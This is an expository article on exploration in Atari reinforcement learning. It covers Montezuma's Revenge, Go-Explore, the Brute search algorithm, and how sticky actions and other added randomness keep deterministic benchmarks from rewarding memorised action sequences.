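# How Deterministic Benchmarks Reward Memorised Routes: Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

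## Montezuma's Revenge as a test of exploration

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game in which the player steers an explorer through an underground Aztec pyramid full of traps. Some thirty years later it became the standard test of exploration in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. On 26 November 2018 Uber AI Labs announced that its new algorithm, Go-Explore, had solved the game. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, reported an average score above 400,000 and a best above 2,000,000, against a previous record average of 11,347. In MIT Technology Review's *Uber has cracked two classic 80s video games*, the Stanford researcher Emma Brunskill called the results very impressive. Within a day, Irpan (2018) noted controversy around them in a blog post, *Quick Opinions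 on Go-Explore*. Go-Explore had searched a version of the game in which the same button presses always lead to the same outcome. This raised the question of whether a benchmark should require only the trained player to handle randomness, or also require the learning algorithm to handle it during training. The Uber team discussed this question a week later and admitted they had not thought deeply about it before.

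### Reinforcement learning and the Arcade Learning Environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by acting on an *environment*. At each step the agent observes the environment's *state*, or current configuration, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the *reward*. In an Atari game, the agent sees the screen, the actions are joystick movements and presses of the fire button, and the reward is the change in the score. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action from what it currently observes. An *episode* runs from the start of a game to its end, usually the loss of the last life, and the agent's score is the sum of the rewards from that episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase this sum.

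The agent learns only from the reward and is never told which action was right. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) describes the resulting choice as one between exploiting and exploring. An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present knowledge, and explores when it takes one that looks worse in order to find out more. Most practical agents of the mid-2010s explored by a very crude rule, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally taking a random one. The rule works well as long as random actions reach a reward fairly often.

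Researchers ran most of these experiments on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in 2013. ALE lets an agent play dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. Researchers usually measure the amount of training in game frames, the single images of the emulated game. An agent typically chooses an action once every four or five frames and repeats it in between, and the skipped frames count too.

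The ALE was meant to encourage the development of a single agent that could do well on as many games as possible, without information specific to any of them. A program that plays one game superbly may owe its success entirely to its designers' knowledge of that game, but competence across sixty games is much harder to build in by hand. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives further reasons for choosing Atari. The games differ enough to demand a range of skills, people find them challenging, and commercial developers made them, so no researcher could shape the tasks to suit a favourite method. The paper also warns that in some games an agent can score highly by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the aim, but score remained the usual measure.

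### The game and its rewards

The Atari 2600 version of Montezuma's Revenge has three distinct levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. The player starts near the top and completes the level by reaching a room in the bottom row. According to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), just to leave the first room the player must climb down and up ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key, then retrace the route and open one of two doors. The player loses a life for most mistakes along the way.

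Keys make the first level harder still. It has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The final room lies behind two doors. As Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, to finish the level a player must therefore leave two of the easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately.

After the third level, the game has nothing new to find, because later levels differ only in the timing of events and the score on the screen. For this reason, Lehman and colleagues said that an agent that reliably finishes three levels has solved the whole game. Most of the points in a very high score therefore come from repeating a level the agent already knows how to finish. Go-Explore's best-known average score, 469,209, came from agents that finished 29 levels on average, or roughly 16,000 points a level.

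Random play makes very little progress in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues report that an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. If each further room were only ten times harder to reach than the one before, a random agent would need hundreds of trillions of steps to reach the tenth room. Most of the experiments in the same paper ran for about two billion frames.

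Researchers call rewards like these *sparse* because they lie so far apart that random actions rarely produce one, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. *Deceptive* rewards do give the agent feedback, but acting on it in the short term leads away from the high scores. A *hard-exploration game* is one whose rewards are so rare or so misleading that random play almost never finds them. In their full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), the Uber researchers named two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, as the benchmarks for these difficulties. Pitfall's rewards are the sparser of the two, with 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms. It also deducts a few points for common mishaps such as running into an enemy, so an agent that learns from those deductions soon learns to stand still, which avoids the penalties but finds no rewards. Montezuma's Revenge is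 more mildly deceptive, in that its doors give an immediate reward but use up a key.

### Scores before Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge became known as a test of exploration because the Deep Q-Network (DQN) failed at it. DQN, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2015, is a neural network that estimates from the screen how much reward each action will eventually bring. It was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of the Atari games. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game on which DQN scored 0% of the average human score, which for this game is about 4,700 points. Many researchers then began to treat progress on the game as progress in exploration generally.

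It is unclear how far those early zeros measured exploration. A random agent occasionally finds the key, so Burda and colleagues argue that agents that never left the first room may not have failed to explore. An agent can find a reward and still learn too little from it. By 2018, several stronger algorithms reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

The main approach was to add an *exploration bonus* (also called intrinsic motivation), an extra reward that an agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent trains on the sum *r* = *e* + *i*, where *e* is the reward from the game and *i* is the bonus. The bonus has to shrink as a state becomes familiar. In a small environment, one can count visits and set *i* = 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has been in that state. The first visit then earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns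 0.1, so the agent tends to move towards less familiar states even when the game gives no reward. Plain counting fails on Atari because two screens are rarely identical, so nearly every state has a count of zero and looks equally new.

Bellemare and colleagues got around this problem in 2016 with the *pseudo-count*. They trained a statistical model that assigns each screen image a probability based on the images seen so far. Let ρ be an image's probability before the model sees it once more, and ρ′ its probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If one more viewing doubles the probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the model has learned a lot from it, and the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. A screen that resembles earlier ones gets a moderate count even if it has never appeared before. The bonus is roughly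 inversely proportional to the square root of the pseudo-count, as it would be with a real count.

After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent without the bonus had seen two rooms, while one with the bonus had seen 15 and averaged 2,461 points. That average rose to 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. On Pitfall, the average score of another learning algorithm, A3C, fell from about −9 to about −156 when Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus, plausibly because an agent that keeps moving runs into things more often.

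Small decisions about the set-up also affected scores considerably. A3C with the bonus averaged 142.5 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames when each lost life ended the episode, and 1,127 when only the end of the game did.

For two years other bonus methods matched the 2016 result without passing it. Higher scores came from agents that learned from recordings of expert human play. In October 2018 researchers at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh published Random Network Distillation (RND), which replaces counting with a prediction task. One neural network, the target, has fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the target's output on every screen the agent encounters. Its error is low on familiar kinds of screen and high on new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

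An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what happens next can get stuck wherever the outcome is random, such as in front of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with such a bonus kept moving between two rooms because random repeats of its actions made it impossible to predict which room it would end up in. RND avoids this problem by having the agent predict the target network's output, which involves no chance. With the RND bonus alone and no access to the game's score, agents still found more than half of the rooms. The bonus also led agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get to jump back and forth over a moving skull, which they did often, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in their experience.

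Lehman and colleagues gave two RND scores as the state of the art, an average of 11,347 and a maximum of 17,500, but these came from different agents. The average appears in the version of the RND paper then under conference review, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2019). It is taken over three training runs of a network that sees only the last few frames. A recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier frames, averaged 8,152 in the same comparison. The maximum came from a longer experiment with recurrent networks, which averaged 7,570. One of the ten runs in that experiment finished the first level, and it did so only once.

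Three runs is a small sample for this game. When Burda and colleagues ran one of their best settings ten more times, the result was far from their earlier five-run average. They attribute the gap mainly to the effect a single choice, such as leaving the first room to the left or to the right, can have on a whole run. Still, RND had passed the human average of 4,753 without demonstrations or reading the emulator's memory, and it often reached 22 of the 24 rooms. Human experts scored much higher, at about 34,900.

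### Determinism and two kinds of overfitting

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the original ALE added none. Every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produces the same outcome, which makes the environment *deterministic*. In a *stochastic* environment, chance affects the starting state or the outcome of an action.

In a deterministic game, a player can do well without using observations. An *open-loop* player follows a fixed list of actions, while a *closed-loop* player chooses each action in response to the current observation. In the first room, the closed-loop player jumps because the creature is close. The open-loop player can get the same score by jumping at a fixed step, because the creature is always close at that step. If the start is delayed by a few frames, the open-loop player may jump too early and die, and any plan that depended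 on the jump then fails. Machado and colleagues noted that, across the ALE, an agent can score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions, without being able to make good decisions in varied situations. They recommended *sticky actions*, which give the emulator a fixed chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. RND was trained under this rule.

Some process still had to find the memorised route. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge needs millions of steps to leave the first room, so finding a route through the whole level is a difficult search problem. The resulting score can therefore be good evidence about the search, even if it is poor evidence about the player.

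*Overfitting to a benchmark* means raising the score by exploiting features specific to the test, in ways that don't carry over to the ability the test is meant to measure. On Montezuma's Revenge, either the agent or the method that trained it can overfit.

An agent can fit one *trajectory*, a sequence of actions and the states they lead to, from the start of a game to some later point. It then plays little besides that route, and the problem shows up within the same game as soon as something disturbs the route. Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that the raw routes Go-Explore found break down in even slightly different states. They then trained neural networks on those routes to remove this weakness.

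A method can also be too specific to one game. Its designers may choose the settings, or the whole design, because they work on Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting agent may then play reliably under noise without showing how well the method would work on other games. The ALE's creators foresaw this danger. In 2013 they chose their settings on some games before running the agent on others they had held back. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers followed this practice inconsistently, and that some adjusted their settings for each game. Go-Explore's highest scores relied on *domain knowledge*, game-specific facts supplied by the researchers: the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held.

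Tuning on the test game can also make it unclear what a score measures. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tuned several bonus methods on Montezuma's Revenge itself and attached all of them to the same modern agent, Rainbow. Every method then beat its originally reported score, and the 2016 pseudo-count method reached 5,000 points, about as well as newer bonuses did. The paper credited most of the gain to the stronger underlying agent. Some of the apparent progress in exploration between 2016 and 2018 may therefore have come from better learning algorithms in general.

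Fixing one of these faults can leave the other in place. Sticky actions will expose an agent that replays a memorised route, but they cannot reveal that its designers spent months fitting the method to a single game. A method that searches for one good action sequence and stores it could succeed on all sixty deterministic games with the same settings. That method would be general, but every agent it produced would still fail at the first unexpected delay.

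## Memorised action sequences and the randomness added to defeat them

The Brute, a search algorithm that predates Go-Explore, finds a high-scoring action sequence in a deterministic Atari game, stores it and replays it. Machado and colleagues, some of whom had developed the Brute, used it to test whether added randomness could expose agents that memorise action sequences. They recommended a form of randomness called sticky actions, which is now the default in the ALE, although many researchers have continued to publish results without it.

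### How the Brute works

Most Atari agents choose each action based on the last few screens. The Brute uses the whole history of the current game, which includes every action so far and the screen and reward that followed it. It stores these histories as nodes in a tree. The root is the empty history at the start of a game, each action leads to a node with a longer history, and the leaves are finished games. Two histories that end in identical screens still have separate nodes, so nothing the Brute learns at one node carries over to the other.

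At each node the Brute stores a value for every action, which is the best further score it has found after taking that action there. In a deterministic game the value follows the rule

*q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max *q*(*h*′, *b*)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward and *h*′ the longer history that results. The maximum is over every possible next action *b*. Once a game has ended, its remaining value is zero, and an action the Brute has never tried at a node has a value of minus infinity. When a game ends, the Brute updates only the values along the path from the new leaf back to the root.

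Suppose the first game earns its only 100 points on the tenth action and then ends. Each of the ten actions now has a value of 100. In the second game the Brute repeats the first six actions, happens to choose a different seventh, and collects 300 points before the game ends. Working back from the new leaf, it gives the new seventh action a value of 300 and raises the six actions before it to 300, because they lead to that choice. The third game will therefore follow the new branch. If the change had earned only 40 points, the first six actions would have kept their value of 100 and the Brute would have gone back to the old route.

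The Brute finds such improvements by occasionally taking a random action. The probability of doing so falls with the logarithm of the number of times the Brute has visited a node, so it seldom changes the opening of a familiar route and searches more in the later parts. (Machado and colleagues give the starting rate as 0.05 in one appendix and 0.005 in another.) Once a random action takes the Brute outside its tree, every action has a value of minus infinity, so it plays at random until the game ends. The designers reasoned that long-term goals matter more than individual actions in most Atari games. If so, improving a few promising routes is a better use of time than exploring every detail.

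This search takes little computation because nothing in the game is random. If an action earned 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, a single try would earn either 100 or 0, and an agent would need many tries to estimate the average of 50. In a deterministic game, one try gives the exact reward and the exact next state. The agent can always repeat the best branch it has found and get the same score, so that score is a lower bound on the best score possible from that point.

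The argument also depends on every game starting in the same state. Resetting an Atari emulator can leave timers and memory in different configurations, and the ALE includes code to prevent this. Without that code, a sequence stored by the Brute might not lead back to the same node.

Randomness during the game disrupts the search more. If each step had a 90% chance of turning out as before, the Brute would repeat a particular 100-step history about once in 38,000 attempts. Most of its games would end in parts of the tree it had never seen, where it would have no stored values.

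### The Brute with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute on the five games that the ALE's creators had chosen for tuning settings. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, an older learning rule that estimates values as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs. Each agent played 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 training episodes. They ran the Brute and Sarsa 24 times per game and DQN five times. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, set to a 25% chance of repeating the previous action.

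| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

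Without randomness, the Brute won on Asterix and Space Invaders, where it scored about twice as much as DQN. It lost to both learning algorithms on the other three games. The Brute must find a good route before it can repeat it, and it plays at random in situations it hasn't seen before. This probably explains its failure on Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, since random moves rarely get the chicken all the way across.

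The Brute did better in an earlier comparison. According to Machado and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015), a summary of the original ALE paper, reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol and predates many of the stronger agents, so the two results do not contradict each other. Both show that an algorithm that cannot generalise could compete with learning algorithms on a benchmark meant to measure general competence.

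With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score on Asterix and about 90% on Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% on Asterix, and its score changed by no more than 3% on the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance fell substantially. That is fair relative to the other algorithms, although Sarsa also lost nearly a fifth of its score on both Asterix and Space Invaders.

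The researchers both trained and scored the Brute under sticky actions. To handle chance, they had to extend the algorithm so that each node estimated the probabilities of different outcomes from those seen so far. The Brute's collapse has two possible causes. A stored route no longer produces the same game each time, and the search tree fills up with histories that the Brute will almost never meet again, which stops it from finding good routes. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

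### Memorisation in other agents

The Brute memorises by design, but an agent can also end up memorising without storing past games. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) studied two sets of agents produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by selection and mutation. The memorising-NEAT agents had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the randomised-NEAT agents on the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action. The randomised agents scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with disturbances.

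Hausknecht and Stone used this pair to judge different ways of adding randomness. A good method, they reasoned, should lower the scores of the memorising agents and leave those of the randomised agents alone. They tried three methods on 61 games:

- A random number of "do nothing" actions at the start, from 0 to 499, changed the memorising agents' score in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero either way. It also hurt the randomised agents considerably.
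- Replacing the chosen action with a random one sharply reduced the memorising agents' scores even at a rate of 0.5% per frame. At that rate a five-minute game of 18,000 frames contains about 90 random actions.
- Repeating the last action with some probability did the most harm to the memorising agents and the least to the randomised ones.

The third method became sticky actions, and Hausknecht was one of the researchers who later recommended it with Machado.

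Hausknecht and Stone also explain why the games' original players did not have this problem. Atari programmers usually produced apparent randomness with a routine that generates a long, scrambled series of numbers from a fixed starting value. Many games advanced this series once per frame, even on the title screen. A person takes an unpredictable time to press start, so each game began at a different point in the series. Other games based their randomness on the player's actions. A program that presses the same buttons on the same frames removes both sources of variation.

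*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), from Microsoft Maluuba, showed how much score memorisation could add to an agent that already played Ms. Pac-Man well. In the game, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agent estimated a separate value for each pellet, fruit and ghost, added the estimates up and took the action with the highest total. It also relied on a good deal of domain knowledge, including the positions of all the objects. It scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for the human baseline and 6,673 for the best earlier agent.

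The team then added what they called an executive memory. Whenever the agent finished a level without losing a life, the system recorded the agent's actions and replayed them when it next faced that level. In a deterministic game, replaying these actions always brings the agent to the next unsolved level in the same condition, so it has to solve each level only once. The system took fewer than 3,000 games to reach 999,990 points, the most the game can display before the counter returns to zero. The highest recorded human score was 266,330.

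van Seijen and colleagues said openly that this experiment exploited a weakness in the evaluation, and that the memory does not generalise. They left it out of their main results. Irpan nevertheless thought of this work when Uber announced Go-Explore. In both cases he found the ideas new and interesting, and thought that the wish for a striking number had shaped how the researchers presented them.

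The usual evaluation method, *no-op starts*, did not protect Ms. Pac-Man against replay. Each game begins with a random number of "do nothing" actions, usually up to 30, which was meant to give some protection. But Ms. Pac-Man opens with a longer idle period during which the player's actions have no effect, so every game reached the first real decision in the same state.

A stricter evaluation, *human starts*, places the agent in positions taken from a recorded human game. Van Seijen and colleagues' system without the memory scored 23,770 on this test, only 6% below its 25,304 from the fixed start, so its score did not depend on a fixed opening. The human baseline fell by 2%. DQN, however, fell from 2,311 to 764, and the stronger Dueling network fell from 6,284 to 2,251. These agents may have played badly because their own play had seldom led them into such positions, rather than because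 they had memorised a route as the Brute does. Either way, their fixed-start scores overstated how well they could play the game as a whole.

### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues wanted a source of randomness that would be easy to add outside the emulator and would not make the games harder for agents that do not rely on determinism. They also wanted the action that the emulator carries out to depend on as little of the past as possible. Under sticky actions it depends only on the agent's new choice and on the last action carried out. If *a*ₜ is the action the agent chooses at frame *t* and *A*ₜ the action the emulator carries out, then

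*A*ₜ = *a*ₜ with probability 1 − ς

*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The *stickiness* ς, the probability that the emulator repeats the last action it carried out instead of the agent's new one, is usually 0.25. The repeated action may itself have been a repeat, so a delay can last several frames.

Suppose the agent switches from "left" to "right" and keeps choosing "right". For the switch to come exactly *k* frames late, the emulator must repeat "left" *k* times, each with probability ς, and then accept "right", with probability 1 − ς. The probability of a delay of *k* frames is therefore

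P(*k*) = ς*ᵏ*(1 − ς)

With ς = 0.25, the switch to a new action is immediate 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame. The 2017 preprint gives the formula for the probability of a k-frame delay as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which swaps the two probabilities. That version would make a quarter of switches immediate and the average delay three frames. The journal version, which Machado and colleagues published in 2018, has the correct formula.

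An Atari frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, so the average delay is under six milliseconds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the manual for the current ALE, the designers chose 0.25 because it was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay in the controls. If an agent repeats each choice for four frames, a new action fails to get through in any of the four frames only one time in 256 (0.25⁴).

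The same small delays are enough to stop a long stored sequence from running exactly as planned. They matter only when the action changes, since repeating "right" while the agent is already moving right makes no difference. A sequence with 20 changes runs exactly as planned only if all 20 take effect immediately, which has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. On average, five of the changes will come late.

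A route can survive a late change if it allows a few spare frames. A plan that holds "right" for slightly longer than the character needs to reach a wall will still get it there. But if the plan is to run for exactly ten frames and then jump a gap, losing two frames makes the character jump before it reaches the edge.

If each late change independently ruins the route with probability *d*, the whole sequence of 20 changes succeeds with probability (1 − 0.25*d*)²⁰. This is 0.3%, as before, if every delay is fatal, about 7% if half are, and about 60% if one in ten is. Real delays are unlikely to be independent, because small errors in position can add up. In games that take their randomness from the player's actions, one late action can also change what the enemies do for the rest of the game. A stored route may therefore work in one game and fail almost at once in another with the same value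 of ς.

### What other kinds of randomness leave exploitable

Before 2018, researchers had tried several remedies for determinism, which made their scores hard to compare. The remedies disturb different parts of a stored route. Machado and colleagues divide them into methods that change only the starting state and methods that add randomness throughout the game.

| Method | What chance decides | What a stored route can still exploit | Main drawback |
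|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | How long the game runs before the agent takes over | Everything after the start | No effect in some games |
| Human starts | Which of a fixed set of positions the agent begins from | Everything after the start | Scores depend on the positions chosen |
| Random action noise | Whether a random action replaces the chosen one | Stretches where a wrong action does no harm | One wrong action can kill a skilful player |
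| Random frame skips | How many frames each action lasts | Stretches where exact timing does not matter | The agent cannot react while an action lasts |
| Sticky actions | How long the previous action continues | Stretches where short delays do no harm | The agent does not know which action took effect |

No-op starts stop the simplest kind of replay, in which an agent plays one list of actions from the first frame regardless of what happens. After the opening, the game is as deterministic as before. With 0 to 30 "do nothing" actions there are at most 31 different starts, so an agent could store a good route for each and use the first screens to tell which one it faces. At worst this takes 31 times as much searching, which is often feasible with a fast emulator. The Brute can do this unchanged, because its histories include observations and its tree divides into separate branches near the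 root.

An agent could often manage with far fewer routes, because "do nothing" has the same effect whether the evaluator or the agent chooses it. An agent that can tell that 12 idle frames have passed could wait another 18 and then play the route it stored for a start after 30. If it can act only once every four frames, it cannot always reach that exact frame, but four routes are enough to cover every case. Both methods require the agent to recognise its starting state, which may be difficult if nothing on the screen moves. Even so, a score from no-op starts does not by itself rule out memorisation.

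Sticky actions prevent this kind of coverage because the possible variations multiply as the game goes on. If a route has 20 changes of action and each can happen either on time or late, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Delays of different lengths add many more. A table with the right response to every combination would amount to a closed-loop policy, since the agent would choose each action according to what had happened so far.

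Human starts put the agent in more varied situations than no-op starts do, but if the set of positions is fixed, an agent could still memorise a route from each. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points and an agent that starts late in the game cannot earn that many. Someone also has to choose the positions, which can introduce a researcher's preferences into a test designed to avoid them.

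Random action noise affects the whole game, but it can penalise good play along with memorised play. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. Even a skilled agent loses a life when the emulator replaces a safe hop with a fatal one. Sticky actions penalise skilled play less, because an agent about to land near the edge can switch to "do nothing" in advance, and the old action will probably have stopped by the time it would matter. This would not work with a fixed random delay, because the old action would continue for the full delay after the agent chose a new one.

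Random frame skips, which OpenAI used in its Gym collection of test environments, are the alternative most similar to sticky actions. Each action lasts for a random number of frames, which disrupts the timing of a memorised route. However, a new action still starts immediately, so the agent has perfect reactions, and it cannot respond to events until the action ends. Machado and colleagues also considered letting the game keep running while the agent decides, as robots and some other games require. This discourages memorisation without any added rule, but the results depend on the computer's speed, and the game becomes deterministic again if communication between the agent and the game is fast enough.

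With sticky actions, every game still begins in the same state, so an agent can learn one general route from that start, along with the small corrections needed when an action comes late, and know very little about the rest of the game. Human starts could expose such an agent where sticky actions would not. The later Go-Explore paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), tested its agents with sticky actions and no-op starts together, on the grounds that no-op starts might add difficulties that sticky actions do not.

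### The current default and how researchers use it

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for both training and evaluation. The ALE has included them since version 0.5.0, with a default 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, says their purpose is to separate research on finding good trajectories from research on building robust controllers. It urges researchers to keep the default and report the setting they use.

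Researchers can still easily choose the deterministic version. The Farama Foundation's manual page *Environments* lists two standard versions of each game. Version v5 follows the 2018 recommendations and repeats actions with a probability of 25%, while NoFrameskip-v4 sets that probability to zero. When the maintainers cut the registered environments from 960 to 210, they kept NoFrameskip-v4 because it was the most popular. If a paper says only that it used "the ALE", readers therefore can't tell whether its agents faced any randomness.

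Some widely used tools adopted the recommendation quickly. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. Its creators found that they usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow, with exceptions such as Rainbow on Space Invaders, but that Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. This is less reassuring than the result from Machado and colleagues, whose two learning algorithms scored lower than in earlier publications in only three of 60 games. Agents that learn closed-loop policies can evidently score lower under sticky actions too, so a modest drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

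In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed a standard called SABER, which requires sticky actions in both training and testing. They also measured how much the 2018 recommendations as a whole changed scores. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's published median across the games was 4.20%, but it was 2.61% when they retrained Rainbow under the recommendations. The difference was nearly as large as Rainbow's lead over DQN under equal conditions, which reflected several years of improvements to the algorithm.

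Sticky actions account for only part of that drop, and the experiment does not show how much. Under the recommendations, the agent also receives no signal when it loses a life, and it must choose among all 18 actions, including those that do nothing in the game being played. Toromanoff and colleagues ran most games only once, because training on the full set took about a year of processor time.

The Go-Explore team observed in 2020 that many recent papers still used the older protocol of no-op starts. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented an agent that beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a common set, and reported its main results without sticky actions. An appendix repeats the experiments with sticky actions in both training and evaluation. The agent still outperformed the human baseline, with slightly lower average scores.

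The researchers attributed that drop to a side effect of sticky actions. Part of their 2022 agent learns to predict which action led from one screen to the next, and the agent uses that prediction to calculate its exploration bonus. Under sticky actions, the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's choice without reporting it, so the agent trains on the wrong action. They expected a version of sticky actions that kept the record of actions accurate to remove most of the gap. Hausknecht and Stone had raised this difficulty in 2015, when they asked whether an emulator that overrides an action should report this to the agent.

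## How Go-Explore searches: storing states, returning to them and exploring onward

Go-Explore first searches a deterministic version of the game for high-scoring routes, then trains a neural network on those routes so that it can handle randomness. Like the Brute, the search phase stores action sequences that rely on the game being deterministic. But the Brute follows its best-scoring branch, so it has no guidance until it finds a reward. Go-Explore keeps a route to every distinct place it has reached, whether or not the place earned points, and explores onward from those places.

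### Detachment and derailment

The Uber researchers designed Go-Explore to fix two weaknesses they suspected in agents trained with an exploration bonus. In *Go-Explore*, they call these detachment and derailment.

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising area before exploring it fully. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new and earns a high bonus. After finishing the east maze, it is unlikely to resume in the west. It has already used up the bonus along the first half of that maze, so it earns none on the way back to the unexplored half. Its neural network has probably also lost the ability to get there, because training on new experience tends to overwrite older skills. Letting the bonus grow back over time could restart the same cycle. The agent could retrain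 on stored experience, but the store would have to be very large, which makes training less stable.

*Derailment* happens when an agent's random exploration stops it from returning to a place it has already found. Most agents explore throughout the episode, for example by taking a random action 1% of the time. If a distant room takes 300 precise actions to reach, the agent completes the route without a random action only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Some random actions are harmless, but a fatal one becomes more likely as the route gets longer. Less randomness makes the return more reliable, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

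An agent could avoid this trade-off by acting predictably in familiar places and randomly in new ones. *First return, then explore* explains why neural networks rarely behave like this. A network is often just as confident about unfamiliar inputs as about familiar ones, so the agent may act predictably where it should experiment. The usual remedy is a bonus for unpredictable actions, but the bonus applies along the whole route, so it causes derailment again.

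Both ideas began as hypotheses, and the most direct evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm rather than from Atari. The arm earned a reward only for picking up an object and putting it on a shelf. The researchers trained a comparison agent with a count-based exploration bonus and examined 20 of its runs. In every run the agent closed both grippers around the object at least once, but in 18 of them it did so less than about a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, even though the rarer state earned a larger bonus.

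This pattern fits derailment, but it would also appear if the agent learned too slowly from a few lucky grasps. A better test would have varied only the amount of random action. There is no comparable measurement for detachment, only the maze example and a plausible reading of other algorithms' low scores.

### The search loop

Go-Explore deals with detachment by keeping a permanent record of the places it has reached, and with derailment by not exploring until it has returned to one of them. It groups similar game states into *cells* and treats each cell as one place. The *archive* is its store of cells, each with the best known trajectory to it. At first the archive holds only the start of the game. Go-Explore then repeats four steps:

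1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to that cell without any random exploration on the way.
3. Take up to 100 random actions from there.
4. Add every new cell reached to the archive, and replace the stored trajectory to a known cell if the new one is better.

In the third step, Go-Explore takes random actions, but each time it has a 95% chance of repeating its last action, so it keeps doing the same thing for about 20 actions on average. Each action lasts four game frames, so 20 actions take about 1.3 seconds of play. A full exploration of 100 actions lasts under seven seconds and contains only about five separate decisions, such as walking right, then climbing, then jumping. If Go-Explore chose afresh every time, the character would mostly jitter on the spot.

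This repetition resembles sticky actions, except that Go-Explore itself repeats the action and records it, so the same sequence will work again in a deterministic game.

For each cell, the archive stores the full action sequence from the start of the game, a saved copy of the emulator's state, the score so far and the length of the route. A new trajectory replaces the stored one if it has a higher score, or if it has the same score and is shorter. Suppose Go-Explore first reaches the foot of a ladder in 300 actions without scoring. A later route that takes 220 actions, also without scoring, would replace it. A 500-action route that earns 100 points from a key would then replace the 220-action route because its score is higher.

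When Go-Explore finds a better route to a cell, it does not change the stored routes to cells further on. The new route may bring the character to a ladder at a different moment, when an enemy is somewhere else, and the old continuation might be fatal. Go-Explore has to find the later cells again from the improved cell. To encourage this, it resets its count of how often it has chosen that cell, which can make it more likely to explore from there again.

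Exploration also stops when the character loses a life, and Go-Explore discards the fatal action. The researchers chose this rule for Montezuma's Revenge partly because a character that dies reappears where it entered the room, and this jump would have interfered with the code that tracks which room it is in.

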